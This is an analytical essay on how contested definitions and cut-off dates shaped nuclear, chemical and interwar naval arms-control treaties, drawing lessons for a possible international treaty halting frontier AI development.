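The treaty deliberately leaves "nuclear explosion" undefined. The American government told the Senate in 1997 that a technical definition would have been unnecessary and probably problematic. A precise list of prohibited activities would have encouraged weapons designers to look for activities it omitted.

According to the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German experts, the negotiators relied instead on an understanding that a prohibited explosion involves a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, in which each splitting atom causes on average more than one other to split. "Zero yield" therefore allows the release of some nuclear energy. A subcritical experiment, in which chemical explosives compress plutonium but the reaction dies out, is legal. VCDNP (2026), a research center in Vienna, explains that a "hydronuclear" test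 is a violation because it goes slightly past the critical point, even though it may release less energy than its own chemical explosive.

A state can hide an explosion of that size quite easily. The treaty's monitoring network can detect the equivalent of 500 tons of TNT, and smaller events in some places, according to APLN (2026), a network of policy experts in Asia and the Pacific. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on June 22, 2020. According to the speech attached to the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), China used decoupling, which means weakening the seismic signal, usually by setting off the device inside a large cavity. DiNanno also repeated an older American charge that Russia had conducted supercritical tests.

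Washington puts the alleged Chinese explosion at 10 tons, one fiftieth of the smallest explosion the monitoring network can reliably detect. NTD's *US Releases New Details on Alleged 2020 Chinese Nuclear Test* quotes Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban treaty's organization, as saying that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded "two very small seismic events" 12 seconds apart. The organization said it could not draw a firm conclusion from the data. China denies the test, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) cited an earlier statement by Floyd that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear explosion. When the Polish research institute PISM published *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) in mid-February, no other government had confirmed the accusation.

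By October the United States was using the accusation against the treaty. *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), from the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports the ban, reports that the American mission to the UN called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, argued that the monitoring system can't verify a standard of zero, though he accepted that all five powers had agreed on what the treaty prohibits. The public dispute is therefore more about detecting tests than about what counts as one. It is also convenient for a government whose president has threatened to resume testing "on an equal basis".

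On-site inspections might settle such cases, but they become available only when the treaty enters into force. It still lacks nine of the ratifications it needs, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. In May 2026 France, Britain and the United States proposed talks on detecting tests of any yield, and in September the American nuclear security agency set off an underground chemical explosion to improve its own detection, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). In November Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement laid out no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

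For AI, the obvious counterpart to zero yield would be a ban on any automation of AI research. It would spare negotiators a fight over percentages, but it is already too late for one because AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Negotiators would be in the same position as the United States, Britain, Russia and France in 1994, when each favored a yield limit that permitted what its own laboratories were doing.

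A treaty may be easier to sign if it leaves a key term undefined. Amodei's phrase "full recursive self-improvement" could work as "nuclear explosion" did, provided that the parties privately meant the same thing by it. The five nuclear powers based their understanding on decades of shared physics, including a sharp line at the critical point. AI researchers have no such line between a model that helps with its successor and one that builds it.

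### The first of January 1967

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before January 1, 1967. Five states qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had first tested in October 1964. Every other state could join only by giving up nuclear weapons for good.

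India already had a plant for separating plutonium, and it first tested in 1974. It called that explosion peaceful, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty's words "other nuclear explosive device" would have covered it anyway. India has never joined the treaty. Its main complaint is that the treaty divides states permanently by whether they had tested before a certain date, which Jaswant Singh, who soon became foreign minister, called "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. India's description is correct, since a state that first tested in December 1966 would have been recognised as a nuclear power, but not if it had tested a month later.

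It is unclear whether the drafters chose the cut-off date to exclude India. Washington and Moscow proposed it in August 1967, when no new country was known to have tested since China, so any date from late 1964 onward would have given the same list of nuclear-weapon states. The list also included China, which was hostile to both of them and had no part in the drafting, and this is evidence against favoritism. But the United States and the Soviet Union were on the list themselves, and they never seriously considered a rule that would have excluded them.

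The date had already passed when the drafters proposed it, so no government could rush to test before it. The test limits lacked this advantage. The United States before March 1976, and France and China in 1995 and 1996, all tested ahead of limits they could see coming.

Changing the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date would need the consent of all five nuclear-weapon states, so governments that wanted to accommodate India eased export rules for it instead. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear exports, exempted India from its rule against selling to states that don't accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. India kept its weapons and placed only part of its civilian program under inspection. Pakistan, which like India has never joined the treaty, got no such exemption.

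An AI treaty could easily include a cut-off like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 date without presenting it as one. For example, it might let only states that had trained a model above some limit by the end of 2026 run the joint laboratory that several proposals would exempt from a halt. The United States and China would almost certainly qualify. France might, depending on how inspectors estimated Mistral's compute, and India and the Gulf states might not. A date already in the past would prevent a last rush of training, but the excluded states could argue, as India has since the 1960s, that the treaty discriminates against them, and some could buy chips and stay outside it.

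### A treaty about tomorrow's plutonium

States make nuclear weapons from the fissile materials plutonium and highly enriched uranium. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to ban their production for weapons, and in 1995 the Conference on Disarmament agreed on a mandate to negotiate one. Negotiations have never properly begun, and Pakistan has been the main state blocking them since 2009.

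States disagree even about the treaty's name. A Fissile Material *Cutoff* Treaty would stop future production and leave existing stocks alone, as an American draft of 2006 explicitly did. Pakistan prefers the name Fissile Material Treaty and wants the treaty to reduce stocks as well. The mandate got around the disagreement by letting any delegation raise stocks in the negotiations, without specifying that the treaty would cover them.

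Russia and the United States each hold hundreds of tons of highly enriched uranium, while Pakistan has about five. Pakistan's concern is India, which also has several tons of plutonium from its power reactors that is not under international inspection. The definition of fissile material therefore matters too. If a treaty counted only weapon-grade plutonium, India could go on separating reactor-grade plutonium, which can also be used in weapons.

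A state with a smaller stock might prefer to delay a cut-off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that India has material for 200 warheads and Pakistan has material for 100, and each adds enough for ten a year. A cut-off today would fix the ratio at two to one, while a cut-off in ten years would fix it at 300 to 200, or three to two. The gap would still be 100, but Pakistan would have material for 200 warheads, which may be as many as it thinks it needs. Its objection to the definition can therefore be sincere and also help it gain time. Pakistan's critics stress the delay, and its production since 2009 gives them some reason to.

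China has the same kind of complaint about warheads. DiNanno expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030, far fewer than the United States or Russia. Trump said in November that when he asks China to stop building warheads, China replies that it will if the United States gives up 2,000 of its own. That is his account of a private exchange, but it fits China's long-standing position that the two largest nuclear powers should make deep cuts first.

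Exempting existing AI models would put Beijing in roughly Pakistan's position. American companies have the strongest models, including some they haven't released, and the annotated draft treaty would let models that exist when it takes effect stay in use. Such a lead normally loses its value within months as newer models appear, but a halt would keep the exempted models the best in the world for as long as the treaty lasted. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask for limits on their use, or for their deletion.

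Deleting a model's weights would be much harder to verify than disposing of uranium. Inspectors can weigh uranium and watch technicians dilute it into reactor fuel, and reversing the dilution takes an enrichment plant. The weights fit on a few hard drives, and no inspector could prove that a company had kept no copy. Washington could therefore correctly reject the demand as unverifiable and keep its advantage.

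Chips resemble fissile material more closely. They are physical, scarce and countable, and the weights are useless without them. A treaty that banned the production of new AI chips but ignored those already installed would be the kind of cutoff treaty Pakistan objects to, and it would preserve the American lead in computing power. The MIRI draft goes further by also bringing existing chips into monitored facilities. But it doesn't require the state with more chips to give any up, and the larger nuclear powers have never accepted the equivalent part of Pakistan's demand, that states with larger stockpiles reduce them.

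## How were the definitions in the Chemical Weapons Convention contested?

Factories make pesticides, plastics and ballpoint ink from chemicals that can also go into nerve agents or mustard gas. Chemical negotiators therefore faced a problem more like AI's than nuclear negotiators did. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in April 1997, defines a weapon by its owner's purpose. It uses lists of chemicals mainly to decide whom to inspect.

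### A purpose and three lists

Article II, in the text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the Convention, treats toxic chemicals and their precursors as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", provided the types and quantities fit those purposes. Diplomats call this rule the general purpose criterion. A toxic chemical is one whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The permitted purposes are peaceful work such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that don't depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

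The condition about types and quantities gives inspectors some outward evidence of intent. A laboratory can justify a few grams of sarin for testing gas masks, but not fifty tonnes. As an example of the limit on types, the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the Convention says that the police may use toxic chemicals but may not use nerve gas to capture escaping prisoners.

Inspectors can't tell from the rule alone which of the world's chemical plants to visit, so an annex lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers those with few or no uses except as weapons or ingredients of weapons. Schedule 2 covers dangerous chemicals that industry uses in smaller quantities, and Schedule 3 covers those it uses widely. Each schedule has its own thresholds for when a plant must declare its work or accept inspection. A chemical missing from the lists can still be a weapon, but the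 American analysis predicted that most states would use the schedules to decide what counted as one.

Negotiators had earlier tried to build a metric into the definition. Bernauer's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), a guide written for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a draft that sorted toxic chemicals into three classes by median lethal dose, the amount that kills half of a group of test animals. Some delegates expected to have to change the cut-offs later so that sulfur mustard, the mustard gas of the First World War, would fall into the most toxic class. The final definition does not specify a lethal dose.

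China objected that the draft gave too little weight to purpose and wanted it to refer to "chemical warfare agents" instead of toxic chemicals. No other delegation supported the change.

### Tear gas and herbicides

The United States used tear gas and herbicides on a large scale in Vietnam, and most other states thought that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 already banned both in war. The protocol's wording was ambiguous, because the English text prohibits "other gases" while the French text prohibits "similar" gases, which could leave out tear gas. In 1969 the UN General Assembly adopted a Swedish-sponsored resolution that defined chemical weapons by their toxic effects on "man, animals and plants". The United States and two other countries voted against it.

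In 1975 President Ford signed Executive Order 11850, which still sets the American position. It renounced the first use of herbicides and tear gas in war, with exceptions for the uses American forces expected to make of them. They could use herbicides on American bases and around their perimeters. They could use tear gas defensively to save lives, such as when controlling rioting prisoners of war, rescuing downed aircrews or stopping attackers who hide behind civilians.

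At the talks in Geneva, many delegations wanted the new treaty to cover both. They argued that armies used irritants to make other weapons more effective, and that irritants could lead to the use of deadlier chemicals. But the Convention bans the use of chemical weapons even inside a state's own borders, so no police force could use tear gas if it counted as a chemical weapon.

Delegations came close to agreement on riot control agents only in the last week of negotiations, according to the committee chairman's account in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992). The chairman feared that, without restrictions, armies would develop a new generation of "non-lethal" weapons that nobody could clearly distinguish from real ones. Under the compromise, states may not use riot control agents "as a method of warfare" and must declare which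 ones they hold. Some delegations had also wanted states to declare details of toxicity and munitions, while others had resisted any declaration at all.

The Convention doesn't define "method of warfare". In 1994 the Clinton administration told the Senate that the phrase ruled out using tear gas in rescues where enemy soldiers were present. The Senate disagreed, and when it approved ratification in 1997 it required the president to leave Ford's order unchanged. The ambiguity had helped negotiators in Geneva reach agreement, and it also let the United States keep its old rules.

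Chayes, Meselson and Smith offered a stricter reading in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*. They pointed out that every riot control agent also meets the definition of a toxic chemical, so the general purpose criterion applies to it. Under this reading, a state that stockpiled tear gas in artillery shells would have to show that the shells were meant for law enforcement. The American analysis instead emphasizes that the Convention defines riot control agents separately from chemical weapons.

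The United States did even better on herbicides. A 1986 draft provision, which the Soviet Union supported, would have barred every party from using them as a method of warfare. The final treaty mentions them only in its preamble, which recognizes an existing prohibition in international law. According to the American analysis, the preamble isn't binding and adds no new constraint, and the existing prohibition comes mainly from a 1977 treaty on environmental warfare and covers only herbicide use that "upsets the ecological balance of a region". That reading would allow the use of herbicides to clear the ground around a base. The treaty's definition of a toxic chemical also covers harm to humans and animals but not to plants, which the 1969 resolution had included.

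### Precursors and binary weapons

A binary weapon holds two chemicals that are less toxic than the nerve agent they form when they mix on the way to the target. The United States decided in the 1980s to produce such weapons. The Soviet Union and its allies then asked for a definition that named the "key component" of a binary system. The Americans, with some Western support, answered that the general definition already covered that component.

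Bernauer thought that anger at the American program had shaped this dispute more than any technical need, because the key chemicals in existing binary weapons were already on the draft lists. But the Soviet bloc reasonably worried that future designers might find components that industry used in huge quantities, which no treaty could ban outright. Only the purpose rule could then distinguish a solvent meant for industry from the same solvent loaded in a shell.

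The final text names key components and covers toxic chemicals wherever they form, including inside munitions. The Soviet bloc got the wording it wanted, which put the United States at little disadvantage, since it had to destroy its chemical weapons in any case. The wording may also have covered the Soviet Union's own weapons. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, reports that published accounts credit the Soviet Union with binary nerve agents, though they contain nothing that outsiders could verify.

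The same states disagreed about toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Western delegations wanted the Convention to cover them because the 1972 treaty on biological weapons had no inspections. The Soviet bloc replied, correctly, that the 1972 treaty already banned toxin weapons. This argument also suited the Soviet Union because it was secretly running a large biological weapons program. The Soviet Union gave way in 1989, and ricin and saxitoxin went onto Schedule 1. Negotiators dropped botulinum toxin from Schedule 2 in the final bargaining because most delegations thought two toxins were enough to represent the category.

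### Cut-offs and the chemical industry

The hardest question about verification in the negotiations was how far inspections should reach into ordinary industry. Some delegations, which the chairman's note doesn't name, wanted thorough inspections of a few plants, some wanted light inspections of many, and some wanted none beyond the three schedules of listed chemicals. The chairman's compromise covers every plant site that makes more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals, or more than 30 tonnes of any one such chemical that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements common in nerve agents and mustard gas. Inspections of these plants would start only in the fourth year.

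The package was fairly favorable to the large chemical producers. The chairman described the 200-tonne cut-off as high and put the inspection cut-offs for Schedule 3 near the upper end of the figures under discussion. Companies that only consumed Schedule 3 chemicals did not have to declare anything. The states with the most significant chemical industries in each region were also to get, as a rule, special seats on the Executive Council, which supervises the Convention between its yearly conferences. The official reason is that inspections burden these states most. That is true, but the seats also give them a large say in how inspections work.

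The schedules were partly the result of trading. One proposal would have deleted six chemicals from Schedule 3, while other delegations wanted to move two of the six, both ingredients of nitrogen mustard gas, to the stricter Schedule 2. The chairman left those two in Schedule 3 and deleted three chemicals. He asked delegations to judge the result together with the exemption for Schedule 3 consumers, which is unrelated to how dangerous the chemicals are.

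Negotiators did not settle how concentrated a listed chemical must be before a mixture is subject to reporting and inspection. In the meantime, a 1998 US law forbade routine inspections and reports for mixtures with less than 10 percent of a Schedule 2 chemical, and US regulations then set the limit at 30 percent. The parties finally agreed on much lower limits for the three toxic chemicals on that schedule, in the OPCW's *Guidelines regarding Low-Concentration Limits* (2009). Mixtures with up to 1 percent are exempt, and those with between 1 and 10 percent are exempt only if the yearly amount of the chemical stays below the level that triggers inspections.

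Suppose a factory's waste stream is 60 tonnes a year and contains 5 percent PFIB, a poisonous by-product of making the raw materials for nonstick plastics. The factory produces three tonnes of PFIB, which is above the one-tonne inspection level, so it must file a declaration under the 2009 guidelines. A factory in the United States would not have to. Until July 2023, an American factory did not have to file even if the same waste stream contained 20 percent PFIB, or 12 tonnes. The government then lowered its limit from 30 percent to 10. The Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2023) explains that the government could not go lower without a change in the 1998 law.

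The practical effect is small. The other two chemicals, amiton and BZ, already come under American arms regulations, and officials expected the new rule to create few if any new reports. But Congress had fixed a cut-off before the treaty's members did, and that cut-off still limits what American officials can adopt. The OPCW was still checking how states had applied the members' decision sixteen years later, in its *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (2025). Congress could similarly limit an AI treaty by forbidding reports on training runs below some number of operations, whatever cut-off negotiators later chose.

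### Weapons left on another state's territory

Japan left large numbers of chemical munitions in China at the end of the Second World War. China estimated that there were about two million, and Japan's estimates were much lower. According to the chairman's note, many delegations wanted states to destroy abandoned weapons on their territory. Others answered that this would "punish the victim", which was China's position.

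Negotiators used small differences in wording to settle who was responsible for the chemical weapons Japan had abandoned in China. Under Article I, each party must destroy the chemical weapons on its territory and all those it abandoned on the territory of another party, so both China and Japan have a legal duty to destroy the munitions. But the annex on verification requires the abandoning state to supply the money, experts and facilities, as China wanted, while the host state need only cooperate. Destruction began in 2010, and Japan has since missed several deadlines.

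Under the definition, weapons also count as abandoned only if a state left them in another state after January 1, 1925, without that state's consent. Belgium and France are therefore responsible for the German shells from the First World War that their farmers still dig up. The American analysis links 1925 to the Geneva Protocol and the approximate end of production of First World War weapons, so the date has an ordinary explanation. A similar cutoff was more useful to the major powers. States may choose not to declare weapons they dumped at sea before 1985, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had dumped large quantities by then.

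Open-weight AI models could cause a similar dispute. If a treaty required the removal of a dangerous model, the state whose company published it and the states where people had downloaded it would each have a reason to say the other was responsible for removing it. China, whose companies publish more of them, might then take the position Japan took.

### Listing the rival's nerve agents

In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed in secret and that weren't named on any of the Convention's schedules. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) write in *Updating the CWC* that Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s but kept them out of the negotiations, partly to protect their intelligence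 sources and partly to avoid publicizing a new weapon.

In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. Russia responded in November with a five-element package, which differed in breadth and in whose research it named.

The joint proposal described a molecule with four variable positions, each of which could hold a chain of up to ten carbon atoms. Kelle calculates how many molecules that covers. There are 879 possible chains, leaving out those that form rings. Two of the positions can hold any chain or a single hydrogen atom, which gives 880 options each. The other two are interchangeable, which gives 879 × 880 / 2 = 386,760 pairs. The total is

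880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 3 × 10^11.

Russia's final version of the same two families allowed only one or two carbon atoms in each position, which left seven molecules. Russia complained that the joint proposal would include substances of low toxicity, and it probably would have. But a chemist could easily evade a list of seven molecules by adding a third carbon atom.

Russia's package also included two families of carbamates, nerve agents of a different kind that the US Army had patented in the 1980s. American researchers had studied them as weapons, but the United States never deployed them. Each side was proposing to list chemicals the other had studied. Both proposals had sound technical grounds. Some carbamates, for example, are reportedly as potent as VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents.

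The fifth Russian element, a group of 14 compounds that some Western books had identified as Novichoks, was weaker. The OPCW's staff found that they didn't meet the criteria for Schedule 1, and Kelle notes that they probably break down too quickly in water to match the stable poison used in Salisbury. Russian officials had cited Western publications as evidence that other countries could have invented Novichoks. Listing these compounds would have given that claim some official support, though nobody has documented that as the motive.

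The Executive Council approved the joint proposal in January 2019 and rejected the Russian package in February. Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, which sent both proposals to the conference of all members. Russia then offered to merge them, but the three Western sponsors refused. In September, Russia dropped the fifth element of its package. CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019) describes how the conference adopted both proposals two months later with a single strike of the gavel, so neither side had to go first.

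These were the first changes to the schedules since 1997, and they took effect in June 2020. States that had already dismantled a laboratory by then didn't have to declare it. Russia had announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the center at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say Novichoks originated. States could see the baseline date coming and had time to prepare, as they did when they hurried through nuclear tests before a limit.

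Two months after the new lists took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok. The OPCW found that it wasn't on any schedule. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control*, the molecule apparently had a different chemical branch from the families in the joint proposal. Russia's package had included a single compound with that kind of branch. The general purpose criterion still made the poison illegal, even though a list with 300 billion entries didn't include it.

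### What counts as law enforcement

The exemption for law enforcement caused the later dispute over chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as strong anesthetics. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of drugs related to fentanyl into a Moscow theater where gunmen held some 800 hostages, and more than 120 of them died, nearly all from the drugs. Moscow could describe the operation as law enforcement. The CBW Events report explains that the term "law enforcement" is ambiguous in the Convention because negotiators needed it to be. A precise definition might have prevented consensus on the whole text.

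Australia, Switzerland and the United States led an effort to close this gap through a conference decision rather than a treaty amendment. The OPCW's scientific advisers had said in 2003 that a safe compound of this kind was unlikely to exist, because the dose that knocks people out is too close to the dose that kills some of them. On December 1, 2021, the conference decided by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions, that the aerosolized use of such chemicals is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. Russia and China voted against.

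The decision's wording is narrow. It does not cover injections or darts, and hospitals can keep using the same drugs. The sponsors gave up little, since no American police force was asking to use fentanyl gas on crowds, while the decision condemned something Russia had done. It could still be right, given how many hostages died. But the vote left the members divided, which earlier consensus decisions had avoided. A state that voted no can say that the decision is the interpretation of 85 governments and that its own is different.

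### An AI counterpart

The Novichok case supports the purpose rule. No government argued that the Salisbury poison was lawful because the schedules omitted it. Russia instead denied responsibility.

But judging a state's intent has proved hard. The Convention lets any party demand a challenge inspection of another at short notice, and the Executive Council can stop one only by a three-quarters majority. No party asked for one in the Convention's first 25 years. Britain took the Salisbury case to the OPCW without even using the formal procedure for requesting clarification.

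An AI treaty modeled on the Convention would ban any system its owner intended for a forbidden purpose, such as attacking power grids or building superintelligence. It would permit other systems as long as their type and scale fitted a legitimate use. Schedules would list the kinds of systems to declare, with a cut-off in training compute or chips for each.

If the Convention's definition were applied to AI, the condition about types and quantities would fail first. Fifty tonnes of sarin is strong evidence of intent because nobody has a peaceful use for that much. A model that finds software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, and since copying it costs almost nothing, the number of copies proves little. In chemistry, industry hardly needs most of the most dangerous substances, so Schedule 1 can be strict without burdening industry much. The most capable AI models tend to be both the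 most dangerous and the most commercially valuable, so a strict schedule would restrict the main products of the leading companies, most of which are American.

A test based on purpose would also miss some of the danger, because a laboratory that loses control of its model doesn't intend to. The Convention doesn't treat a plant as a weapons factory for unavoidably making a Schedule 1 chemical as a by-product, provided the chemical is no more than 3 percent of the plant's output and the plant accepts inspection. Dangerous abilities in AI models are also often by-products of general training, but inspectors couldn't measure them as a percentage of output.

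Each government would also seek its own exemptions, as the United States did for tear gas. American negotiators would probably want the permitted purposes to include cyber defense, and Chinese negotiators would probably want public security. Both terms could cover many activities, and if the parties left them vague to get a deal, each state would interpret them for itself.

Lists of AI systems would invite the same exchange as in 2018, with each side naming the other's projects. Beijing might list agents built to break into networks, and Washington might list open-weight models above a certain ability. The breadth of each entry would matter as much as its subject. A narrow entry for one model would miss the next version, while an entry for everything derived from that model could cover thousands of harmless products. Negotiators would also have to work much faster than the Convention's members,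 who took 20 months after Salisbury to change the schedules. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite, a compute cut-off that was right at the start would be about six times too high after 20 months (3^(20/12) ≈ 6.2).

A state accused under a treaty on AI halt thresholds would have an easier defense than Russia had. Police found more of the Salisbury poison in a perfume bottle. A nerve agent in a perfume bottle has no plausible innocent explanation, so a guilty government has to deny that the bottle was its own. A government with a model that can disable power grids could admit that it had built the model and say that it was testing its own grid.

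## How can a self-serving definition be recognized and corrected?

In 1932 some sixty governments asked their military experts to decide which weapons were offensive, and most of the experts classified their own countries' weapons as not offensive. The World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva that February under the League of Nations, adopted the British idea of "qualitative disarmament" in April. This meant banning the worst kinds of weapons instead of capping the numbers of every kind. Under the resolution, reproduced in Hansard (1932), the record of the British Parliament, expert commissions had to select the weapons that were most specifically offensive, most effective against national defense or most threatening to civilians.

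Hardly anyone opposed this in principle. But three days after the vote, a British admiral told the naval experts that the resolution did not apply to the sea, according to an Auckland Star article in the newspaper archive Papers Past.

### Whose weapons were offensive

The naval experts could not agree on a common text, so their report, in the League of Nations' *Conference for the Reduction and Limitation of Armaments* (1932), lists the answers by delegation. These are the main ones on whether each type of ship was specifically offensive:

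| Delegation | Battleships | Aircraft carriers | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | Yes |
| Britain | No | Depends on the aircraft | No, but a threat to civilians |
| Japan | No | Yes | No |
| France | Only if larger than their own protection requires | No | No |
| Italy | Yes | Yes | Only if battleships disappear |
| Germany | Above 10,000 tons with guns over 11 inches | Yes | Yes |
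| Soviet Union | Above 10,000 tons with guns over 12 inches | Yes | Yes, especially above 600 tons |

The United States and Britain, which had the largest battle fleets, argued that battleships can't operate well without other ships and are the backbone of defense for countries with long sea routes. France, which had a large submarine force, joined eight other delegations in calling the submarine the best defense of small and medium navies. Germany drew its line for battleships at the limit the Versailles Treaty of 1919 had set for German ships, and it was building "pocket battleships" up to that limit. Time reported that when a French delegate called these ships definitely offensive, his German colleague brought up the wartime blockade of German ports by big ships.

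Japan and Italy fit the pattern less well, since Japan had carriers and Italy had battleships. But a state can gain by banning a weapon it owns if its rival has more of them. The 1922 Washington naval treaty allowed Japan 60 percent of the American tonnage in both carriers and battleships. The Dominion's *Naval Strengths* (1932) reports that in December 1932 Japan proposed abolishing carriers and allowing itself eight battleships to America's eleven, or 73 percent of the American number.

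On land, the argument was mainly about tanks. The United States wanted to abolish them all. Britain proposed to treat tanks above about 25 tons as offensive, and by July it was advocating a limit of 20 tons. The government told Parliament that lighter tanks were "an essential compensation for lack of numbers" in a small volunteer army (recorded in Hansard). France, whose heaviest tank, the Char 2C, weighed about 69 tons, argued that only tanks of at least 70 tons were offensive because only those could attack permanent fortifications.

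### Telling interest from honest disagreement

A definition is suspect if its proposer would reject it after trading places with the rival. Usually nobody can test this, but the Versailles Treaty came close. The victors barred Germany from having tanks, submarines, military aircraft and large battleships. The German delegation told the naval experts that these clauses already answered their question, because the victors had written them to make German aggression impossible. Britain and France would not accept the same limits.

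Negotiators can also apply the test to arguments. The Auckland Star article pointed out that France defended its tanks the way Britain defended its battleships, by arguing that they could not attack alone and that defenders needed them. Britain accepted that argument for its ships but not for heavy tanks.

The test is weak because states in different situations can have different real needs. Britain lived on seaborne imports, and its government told Parliament that it might need ships in distant parts of the world at the same time (Hansard). A German admiral in charge of the British navy would probably have wanted battleships too. Negotiators of a halt treaty could apply the test by asking whether Washington would still count a teacher model's compute toward its student's total if American companies were distilling Chinese models, and whether Beijing would still exempt open-weight models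 if the best ones were American. If the answer to either question were no, the other side would have good reason to ask for a concession in return, though it would not have proved bad faith.

Another sign is a view that changes when the state's own program does. The conference's expert talks lasted only weeks, too short for programs to change much, but the French position on tanks shifted. Hugh Gibson, the acting head of the American delegation, reported in May that the French remarks seemed to contradict what the Americans knew of the French position. France had held that medium tanks could be offensive and that very heavy ones were defensive because they couldn't travel far. No new French tank explains the change. A more likely reason is a British proposal that would have banned the heaviest French tanks, though the evidence for the earlier French view is an American summary.

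States also change their minds when they learn something or when their governments change. Germany called submarines and all tanks offensive in 1932 and was building both by 1935, but Hitler had taken power in between. In slow-moving fields, this test also tends to produce a result only after everybody has signed, as happened when Washington and Moscow swapped arguments over the Backfire bomber. It should work better for AI, where the leading program in a field can change within a year. If a government's preferred metric changed each time its companies' ranking did, the other side would notice during the talks.

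Negotiators can also ask whether a definition leaves out an equally dangerous program that the proposer runs. The United States opened the discussion of offensive weapons in April with a plan to abolish tanks, heavy mobile guns and poison gas. André Tardieu, the French premier, objected that it covered only land weapons, as The Dominion's *10,000-Ton Limit* (1932) reports. Castle (1932), the acting secretary of state, had told the American delegation to discuss only land weapons and not to mention bombers or submarines for the moment. By the summer the Americans were offering to abolish all tanks, large mobile guns and bombers, but only a third of the battleships.

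Hungary made a cruder proposal, to classify river warships above 250 tons with guns over 105 millimeters as offensive, but only on European rivers. Romania and Yugoslavia, its neighbors on the Danube, had such ships and called them defensive. The naval experts replied that other continents had them too, and declined to give an opinion. Japan had tried something similar in 1927, when it proposed naval limits that did not cover small submarines and carriers under 10,000 tons, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *From 1 June to 1 July* (1927). Two years later it began building a carrier designed to stay below that size.

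Somebody still has to judge which programs are equally dangerous, which is the original dispute. Asking other countries doesn't settle it, because their answers can be self-serving too. The United States, Britain, Australia and Japan thought that no battleships were offensive. Nineteen other delegations thought that at least the larger ones were, but most of the nineteen had no large battleships to lose.

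Finally, a researcher can compare what officials said in public with what they wrote to each other. Publicly, the American delegation gave technical reasons why battleships were not offensive. The U.S. State Department's *List of Papers*, which summarizes the telegrams, shows that on April 9 the delegation asked Washington to approve a statement on including battleships among the weapons to be abolished. Washington refused and told the delegation to discourage any comparison between ships and land weapons. Two days later, Washington explained that American public opinion expected the land powers to contribute as much as the naval powers had. This was a fairly respectable bargaining reason, since the United States had scrapped many ships under the 1922 treaty, but it has no bearing on whether battleships are offensive.

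The record on carriers is similar. The Americans publicly described a carrier as a vulnerable floating aerodrome, useful mainly for scouting and protecting the fleet. But Gibson privately told Washington that the delegation hesitated to suggest naval cuts because it could not estimate from Geneva how they would affect American strength relative to Japan.

Private records usually become public long after the talks, and mostly from governments that open their archives. An American officer, Colonel Strong, told Gibson that the technical experts had failed to define a tank because the defeated powers wanted to abolish everything the peace treaties had denied them, France wanted no restrictions on mechanized warfare, and Britain feared for its lighter vehicles. The account is plausible, but Strong attributed no motive to his own side. If only one party to an AI treaty published its files, that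 party would look like the only one with motives.

A concession against interest can be weak evidence of sincerity if the country's case does not depend on the point conceded. Britain wanted to abolish submarines, yet it said that they were neither specifically offensive nor especially effective against national defense. The resolution joined its three criteria with "or", so Britain could concede those two and still argue for abolition on the third, the threat to civilians.

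### Trading unequal limits

If both sides' definitions are self-serving, negotiators can trade concessions instead of looking for a neutral definition. Britain and the United States eventually did this with cruisers, medium-sized warships that scouted for fleets and guarded trade routes. A 1927 conference in Geneva had failed because Britain wanted many cruisers with 6-inch guns to protect its empire's shipping, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones with 8-inch guns.

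In April 1929 Gibson proposed a formula, known as the yardstick, for converting ships of different sizes, ages and guns into common units. The idea went back at least to 1921, when the American secretary of state asked the navy for one, according to a lecture at Kansas State University. The yardstick didn't end the quarrel over which navy was stronger. One critic called Gibson's speech a "complete surrender" to Britain, according to a report on Papers Past, while *The American Fleet*, also on Papers Past, used yardstick figures to argue that the American navy was superior.

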